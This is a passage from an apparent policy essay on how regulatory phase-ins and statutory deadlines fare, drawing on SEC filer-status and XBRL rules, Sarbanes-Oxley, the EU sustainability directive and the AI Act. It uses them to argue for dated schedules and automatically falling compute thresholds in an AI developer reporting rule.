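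Congress has been less successful at setting deadlines for agencies. The Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law in December 2022, told nine federal bodies to agree on common data standards within two years. They proposed standards in August 2024, received over 140 comment letters, and published the final version in June 2026, about 18 months late. Each agency must then write its own rules to apply the standards. Agencies usually suffer no penalty for missing a statutory deadline, unlike companies, which can lose the use of a convenient form if they miss a filing date.

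In May 2026 the SEC proposed reducing disclosure requirements for smaller companies. The threshold for a large accelerated filer would rise from $700 million to $2 billion, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*. Newly listed companies would also have to wait 60 months, up from 12, to enter that class. All other companies could give investors less information. The SEC estimates that this group would grow from 64.6% of public companies to 80.8%, as Mondaq reports.

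The proposal does not change the tagging rules, but the SEC asks whether companies with assets of $35 million or less should be exempt from XBRL in some or all of their regular reports (XBRL US, 2026). The dispute that CIFiR wanted to postpone is therefore still open 17 years after the SEC's rule.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor, supports simpler categories but opposes the proposal. He argues that Congress gave new companies lighter requirements as a temporary "on-ramp", with conditions for leaving it, and that the SEC would make those requirements the permanent default for any company below the new threshold. The longer wait would also help some large companies. Anthropic's share offering alone would raise around $60 billion, but the company would apparently stay in the lighter class for its first five years on the market if the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged.

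A separate proposal would let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. By 8 August, 99.5% of more than 170,000 comment letters opposed it, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The letters show that readers of company reports will defend them when the loss is easy to see, though not that those readers are right. But few people would notice if a small company stopped tagging its reports.

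### Phase-ins that lawmakers cut short

Fixing a date in advance does not guarantee that it will hold. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's auditor to report on its internal controls, the procedures meant to keep its accounts accurate. Larger companies started with financial years ending in late 2004. The SEC originally told small companies to follow in 2005, but repeatedly postponed the auditor's report, the last time to financial years ending after mid-June 2010. In July 2010, before the first of these reports was due, Congress permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million.

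The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 also set staggered start dates for three groups of companies. The largest listed companies reported on financial year 2024, other large companies were to report on 2025, and smaller listed ones on 2026. In April 2025 the EU postponed the second and third groups by two years. Early in 2026 it limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, which removed most of the companies still waiting to start.

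The EU's AI Act has had similar trouble. A postponement of its rules for high-risk systems took effect in July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

XBRL's third phase had several advantages over these. It started only 29 months after the SEC issued the rule, so opponents had little time to organise. Complying also cost much less than an audit of internal controls or a sustainability report. By the time the House voted on exemptions, small companies had been tagging for three years and had already paid the start-up costs.

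### Corrections and lobbying

One argument for such cuts is that lawmakers who start with large companies in order to learn should be free to decide that the rule isn't worth extending. Sarbanes-Oxley is the best example, because Congress had more than five years of experience with larger companies and the cost of the audit burdened small companies most. Hensarling claimed in the 2016 debate that only about half of the eligible companies used the exemption, because investors wanted the others to keep the audit. He gave no source, but if he was right, the exemption saved money mainly at companies whose investors cared least about the audit.

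The opposing view is that companies waiting for their turn will lobby against a rule whether or not it works. Companies in the first group have already paid to set up their systems and may even want their competitors to bear the same cost, while those in the last group can still avoid it entirely. The people who would use the reports are scattered, and many have never seen one. A campaign for an exemption is therefore poor evidence that a rule has failed.

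A better test is whether lawmakers relied on results from the companies that had already started. The EU's postponement does badly on this test because the first group was still publishing its first reports in April 2025. Officials could know what the reports cost to prepare but had hardly any evidence of their value.

The XBRL bills also do badly. The case for them relied heavily on one company's costs and a tiny survey, although a survey covering 1,299 small companies was available. H.R. 1965, which became part of H.R. 1675, would have required the SEC to change its rules within 60 days, then given it a year to report on whether tagging was worth the cost. If Congress was unsure about the benefits, it could have asked for the study first.

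### Dates for an AI rule

If all developers above the threshold start together, there is no second group of large developers to lobby for an exemption. But several later steps would remain, including the more detailed fields in the fifth report, the end of liability protection and the short form for smaller developers. The original rule should set a date for each.

With so few filers, the agency doesn't need a firm date to attract software suppliers. But a date would help outside assessors, who need time to hire people who can read a developer's job logs.

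The agency will sometimes need to delay a step. The rule could let it postpone one item at a time, for up to six months, if it publishes reasons based on the reports it has already received. Exempting a whole class of developers should require a new rule with public comment.

Even a firm schedule can be too slow. Suppose an AI rule took 29 months to reach its last group, as the SEC's did. Even if training efficiency improved only threefold a year, a developer could by then use fewer than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, to match a model that needed 10^26 when the agency issued the rule. A schedule of two or three years may be reasonable for refining the questions, but the list of developers who must answer them needs to change faster.

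### Updating the thresholds

The three main laws allow for change in different ways. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold without a new act, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for doing so. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Act's general review is much slower, with the first report due in August 2029 and then another every four years.

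California's method is slower because only the legislature can adopt the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so even the first recommendation, due on 1 January 2027, would probably not change the threshold before 2028. New York also wrote its thresholds into the statute, so its new office cannot change who has to report.

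The EU's method is the best of these. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about a third during a three-month wait and by more than 80% during California's one-year wait. But the Commission still has to decide to act, and it may face the same pressure the SEC did to leave new companies out.

An automatic formula would avoid the need for a decision. Lawmakers already use formulas to adjust dollar thresholds. According to the Congressional Record, H.R. 1675 would have adjusted a separate disclosure threshold every five years to account for inflation. That threshold applies to shares that private companies give to employees. At 3% inflation, it would rise by about 16% in five years. A compute threshold that fell threefold a year would fall by a factor of 243 over the same period, from 10^26 to about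 4 × 10^23.

A formula that strong needs limits, especially since estimates of efficiency gains are uncertain. The threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless the agency published evidence for a different rate, and the agency's decision would last only one year. Developers covered only because the threshold had fallen would file the short form, while those close to the frontier would continue to file the full one. Newly covered companies would still have a reason to lobby each year, but a weak one, because they would be trying to avoid only about 40 hours of paperwork.
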